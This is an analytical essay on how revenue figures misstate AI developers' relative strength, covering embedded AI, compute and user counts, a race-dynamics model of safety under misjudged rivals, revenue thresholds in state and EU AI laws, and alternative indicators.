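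The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI depends partly on accounting. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) points out that when a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own cut of such sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts cloud sales at roughly $1 billion of Anthropic's $4.5 billion revenue in 2025. If the proportion was the same in the third quarter of 2026, leaving out all of those sales would cut Anthropic's revenue to about $13 billion, still more than OpenAI's. Cloud sales would have to be 41% of Anthropic's revenue for leaving them out to close the gap.

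The computing column also leaves out embedded AI. Epoch AI tries to exclude the chips that Google and Meta use to recommend advertisements, though it accepts that they can't be separated cleanly. Its 90% interval for Google DeepMind is 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, so Google could easily have the most computing power of the five developers covered. Together, the five had about 6 million H100 equivalents in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at around 20 million in May 2026.

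The ranking by users depends on which products count. AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026, which would put Google first. Microsoft said in October 2025 that 900 million people a month used some AI feature in its products, six times the number who used its Copilots. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a dataset built from public reports, highlights chatbots over features such as AI Overviews. Its revenue data focuses on "pure-play" AI companies, and it does not yet cover Alibaba because too little data is available. These choices are reasonable, but a chart based on them will favour companies that sell AI directly.

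### What revenue leaves out of strategic weight

Strategic weight, or power to compete, depends in large part on being able to keep paying for AI. In the third quarter, Google's operations produced two and a half times as much cash as Anthropic had in revenue. Meta nearly doubled its capital spending in a year (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*), without reporting any AI revenue of its own. But their older businesses can't pay for everything, and both companies spent more on equipment in the quarter than their operations brought in.

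A profitable company can also tolerate losses for longer. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion was larger than its revenue. A loss of the same size would have reduced Alphabet's operating profit of $40.6 billion by about a quarter, and Alphabet could have covered it without outside funding. OpenAI needs investors to stay confident in its growth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue had not risen for two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. So far, investors have been willing to fund very large losses, so profitability may only become a decisive advantage if they stop.

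A company that already has users can put AI in front of them through its existing products. AI Mode passed 1 billion monthly users within nine months of its global launch, and Pichai said more than 140 million people used Ask YouTube, which answers questions about videos, in June 2026. A new company would have to find those people one by one. But distribution doesn't guarantee that people will want the product enough to pay for it. For example, only a small share of Microsoft's office seats have Copilot.

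People who use a product also produce data for its maker. Judge Mehta found in 2024 that Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined. In 2025 he ordered it to share some search data with competitors, which suggests he thought the data gave it a real advantage. Clicks are most useful for improving search and advertising. They probably do little to make a model better at programming, where Anthropic and OpenAI can learn from their own customers.

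Revenue also excludes the AI that a laboratory uses to build its next models. OpenAI earns nothing when its own researchers use its coding agents. Epoch AI valued that use at API prices and found that it had recently been doubling roughly every month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend can't last long. Doubling agent use also doesn't necessarily double the amount of research.

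The evidence from Google is mixed. Pichai said in July 2026 that a Chrome browser team was on track to finish two years' work in three months using Google's own agent tool. Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu credited this kind of self-improvement with the recent leap in Google's models. Yet in October, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The Chrome example is a forecast about one software project, and Kavukcuoglu did not quantify the effect.

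Using AI for research can make a company look weaker while it is trying to get ahead. Suppose a developer sells the output of 60% of its chips and uses the other 40% for research. If it moves a third of the chips that earn revenue to research, its research capacity rises by half, but its revenue falls by a third and it drops in a revenue ranking.

### When older products count as AI

Analysts can also count too much. Google and Facebook used machine learning to rank advertisements long before ChatGPT, so an analyst can truthfully call nearly all of their revenue "AI revenue." Whether Meta is ahead of Anthropic's $17.0 billion depends entirely on how the analyst defines AI revenue.

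| What counts as Meta's AI revenue | Amount in a quarter | Compared with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sales of AI | None reported | Behind |
| Everything advertisers spend through Advantage+ | About $19 billion, from July's run rate | Ahead |
| All advertising, because AI ranks it | $63.1 billion | Far ahead |

Incremental revenue would be the fairest comparison, because Anthropic would have almost no revenue without AI. To match Anthropic's revenue, AI would have to account for 27% of Meta's advertising revenue or 21% of Google's. Nobody outside those companies knows whether it does, because the published experiments cover only recent improvements.

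Relabelling a whole part of a company causes a similar problem. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* reports revenue of $76.8 billion for "Agents and Infra", which is 83% of the company's total and four and a half times Anthropic's revenue. Counting all of that as AI revenue would include ordinary software licences, such as those for Windows Server. It would also leave out Microsoft's search and advertising business, including Bing, which uses AI to rank advertisements and answer questions but is in the "Devices and Consumer" segment.

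### Comparing the United States and China

The same errors affect comparisons between countries. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But it also found that the Chinese companies make money in five ways, including indirectly through cloud services and advertising.

Chinese companies depend more than American ones on free or cheap products, cloud platforms and contracts with large organisations, according to Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money*. ByteDance has connected Doubao to online shopping, so a purchase that began with a question to the chatbot could appear as e-commerce revenue. Alibaba reported triple-digit growth in its AI-related products, according to Fortune (2026), but without a starting figure, the growth rate can't show how Alibaba compares with other companies.

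Some rankings leave out the Chinese companies most likely to embed AI. ForkLog described one that excluded apps from Alibaba and Tencent because both companies are large and publicly listed. OpenAI and Anthropic led the ranking, and the highest-placed Chinese company, in 20th place, makes an app for identifying plants. A reader could easily conclude that China has barely started, when the ranking mainly compares startups.

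Token counts give a very different impression, placing ByteDance roughly level with Google. ByteDance's Doubao was processing over 50 trillion tokens a day in December 2025, according to Caixin Global, or about 1.5 quadrillion a month. Google's monthly total two months earlier was 1.3 quadrillion. However, tokens vary too much in usefulness for this comparison to settle who is ahead.

*Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, connects China's open AI models with its strength in industry. A factory can download an open model and run it without paying the developer. Any gain then appears in the factory's costs or sales, not in the developer's revenue.

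Counting embedded AI would probably narrow the gap between the United States and China, but it might not close it. American companies also embed AI on a huge scale and have large advertising businesses. Some Chinese developers have also struggled to sell anything at a profit. Zhipu AI lost 2.36 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million yuan in the first half of 2025. Low revenue can be a sign of unmeasured value or of customers who won't pay, and an analyst needs other evidence to tell which.

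### A model of a race

These misjudgements could matter for safety as well as for investors, because developers and states may change their speed and caution depending on how close they think their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of these race dynamics.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

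A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A larger μ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when:

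s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

Suppose every team knows the others' capability and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To win, the second team would have to set its safety just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). It gives up when s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e). To make it give up, the leader can set its safety no higher than Δ/e, so it has to take large risks if the gap is small.

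In the case between these two, each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

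In the model, a race is always safest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. It is usually more dangerous when teams know their rivals' capabilities than when they know only their own, because a leader with a close rival takes fewer safety precautions. The exception is when enmity and μ are both low, as in the second row. Adding teams also makes a race more dangerous in most cases.

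### What happens when rivals misjudge each other?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that whatever teams know is true, but missing or relabelled AI revenue could make a team confident in a false belief. Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1 and a true gap of 0.6. The leader chooses its safety level first, and its rival then decides whether to undercut it. With correct beliefs, the leader again chooses a safety level equal to the gap.

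| What the leader believes | Leader's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap is 0.6 (correct) | 0.6 | Leader | 40% |
| The gap is 0.2 (rival overrated) | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |
| The gap is 0.9 (rival underrated), but the rival knows the truth | 0.9 | Rival, with safety just under 0.3 | About 70% |
| The gap is 0.9, and the rival believes it too | 0.9 | Leader | 10% |

Overrating a rival doubles the chance of disaster. A developer might overrate a competitor if it believed that all of the competitor's advertising revenue came from advanced AI. Underrating a rival is safer only if the rival makes the same mistake. Otherwise the leader takes more care than its real lead allows, and a more reckless rival wins. Anyone who judges companies by AI revenue could underrate Google in this way, because Google knows what its AI earns and outsiders don't.

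This extension probably overstates how much revenue matters to the developers themselves. They can test one another's released models, which gives them much better evidence of capability than a sales figure does. Investors, legislators and governments are more likely to rely on revenue, and they influence how much money and political support each developer gets.

Developers have to guess about what their rivals have not released, and some of those guesses reach the public. Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic's computing capacity relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. In the memo, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of its own, but Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips, rapid growth late in the year, or a mistake by OpenAI could explain the difference. OpenAI also had an interest in how its investors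 saw Anthropic.

### Would better measurement calm a race?

People who think better measurement would help can point to the danger of overrating rivals. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence agencies had lowered their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, fewer than the United States had. Better information removed a reason for panic. Measurement is also necessary for any agreement to slow down, since neither side will keep to limits if it can't check that the other does too. Armstrong and colleagues warn in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

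The argument that measurement speeds up a race starts from the same paper's main result, that a leader takes more risks when it can see a close rival. Correcting for embedded AI would mostly raise the standing of Google, Meta and the large Chinese companies, so the race would look closer. In the loop that You and Bye describe, better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing and so for better AI. Proof that embedded AI earns far more than people thought could also strengthen that loop by encouraging investors to fund even more computing.

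The missile case also supports this side, because better information did not end the rivalry. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles after learning that it was ahead.

Whether measurement helps depends on what is measured and who sees it. In the model, telling developers exactly how close their rivals are raises risk. The model is little help in judging the effect of disclosing how much each developer spends on safety, or whether it is keeping an agreement, because every team's safety level follows from its capability and enmity. A regulator could collect figures on embedded AI in confidence, which would improve its own decisions without giving competitors a ranking.

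### Do laws with revenue thresholds miss embedded AI?

Three American states use revenue to decide which AI developers have the heaviest duties. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If the developer and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks.

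The threshold counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue from advertising and office software, as well as the revenue of companies under common ownership. Google and Meta would pass it even if they had never sold any AI, so they count as large however hard it is to measure their embedded AI. A group also can't avoid the threshold by putting its laboratory in a separate subsidiary with no sales.

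New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also has a $500 million threshold. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law that will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

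Revenue thresholds are more likely to miss a new laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and sold almost nothing. New York's original test, based on spending, would have covered it. California's law also lags because it uses the previous year's revenue, so a developer whose revenue grows from $400 million to $4 billion in one year doesn't become "large" until the following January.

The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold for makers of general-purpose models. Revenue matters mainly for fines, which can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover. The Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market, whether or not it charges for them. Under the Act's preamble, a general-purpose model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into its own product and offers that product in the EU. The duties don't apply to a model used only for internal processes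 that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

The table applies the California and EU rules to four hypothetical companies, each of which has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Company | Large frontier developer in California? | Duties for general-purpose models in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Earns $10 billion from search advertising and uses its general model only to write answers in its search engine | Yes | Yes |
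| Earns $10 billion from advertising and uses its model only to rank advertisements | Probably not, because the model isn't general-purpose | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Sells access to a general model and earns $100 million | No, but it has the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer | Yes |
| Earns $10 billion from other products and uses a general model only for its own AI research | Yes | Probably not, while the model stays internal |

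Building a model into a product is therefore not much of a loophole in either Europe or California. The bigger gaps are for models that do only one job, however large, and, in Europe, for models that a company keeps for its own research. California's law covers internal use by requiring large developers' frameworks to address catastrophic risks from it. This difference will matter more if AI does a growing share of AI research.

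Some of California's duties are harder to apply to embedded AI. A developer must publish a report when it makes a new model available to a third party. Someone who types a question into AI Mode is clearly using a model, but it is less clear whether people are using a general model when it reads their posts in the background to decide what to show them next.

### What could replace revenue?

No single indicator would do the job, and each would give companies a reason to improve the number instead of the thing it measures.

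| Indicator | What it adds | How a company could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Covers research and free products | Assign chips to advertising on paper, or use a partner's chips |
| Tokens processed | Covers free use | Generate answers that nobody asked for, or use wordier models |
| Users | Shows distribution | Count everyone who sees an AI feature |
| Incremental revenue from holdouts | Measures embedded AI directly | Give the control group an unusually poor product, or publish only the best tests |
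| Cash from operations | Shows who can keep spending | Delay paying suppliers until the quarter ends |
| Results on independent tests | Measures capability | Train on similar questions, or hold back the strongest model |
| AI's share of research work | Hints at future progress | Choose tasks that AI does well |
| Job adverts | Hints at the plans of secretive companies | Advertise vague jobs, or ones it won't fill |

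One of these distortions is "token-maxxing", which means using as many tokens as possible whether or not the work gets better. Millward reports that Satya Nadella doesn't want customers to do this. Companies can also report growth without giving the total. Nadella said in October 2026 that daily Copilot users had risen nearly 50% in a quarter, but Microsoft didn't say how many there were.

Companies have a reason to describe jobs accurately in adverts, because misleading descriptions attract the wrong applicants. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, used adverts to infer the strategies of Chinese laboratories that reveal little else. Adverts can show what a company is trying to do, but not whether it is succeeding.

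It is much harder to distort several indicators consistently than to distort one, so the best protection is to estimate the same thing in different ways. Epoch AI used OpenAI's electrical power to estimate the company's computing capacity at the end of 2025 and got 1.74 million H100 equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gave 1.64 million. The same check is much harder for Google, which owns its chips and doesn't publish how it divides them among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its advertising business.
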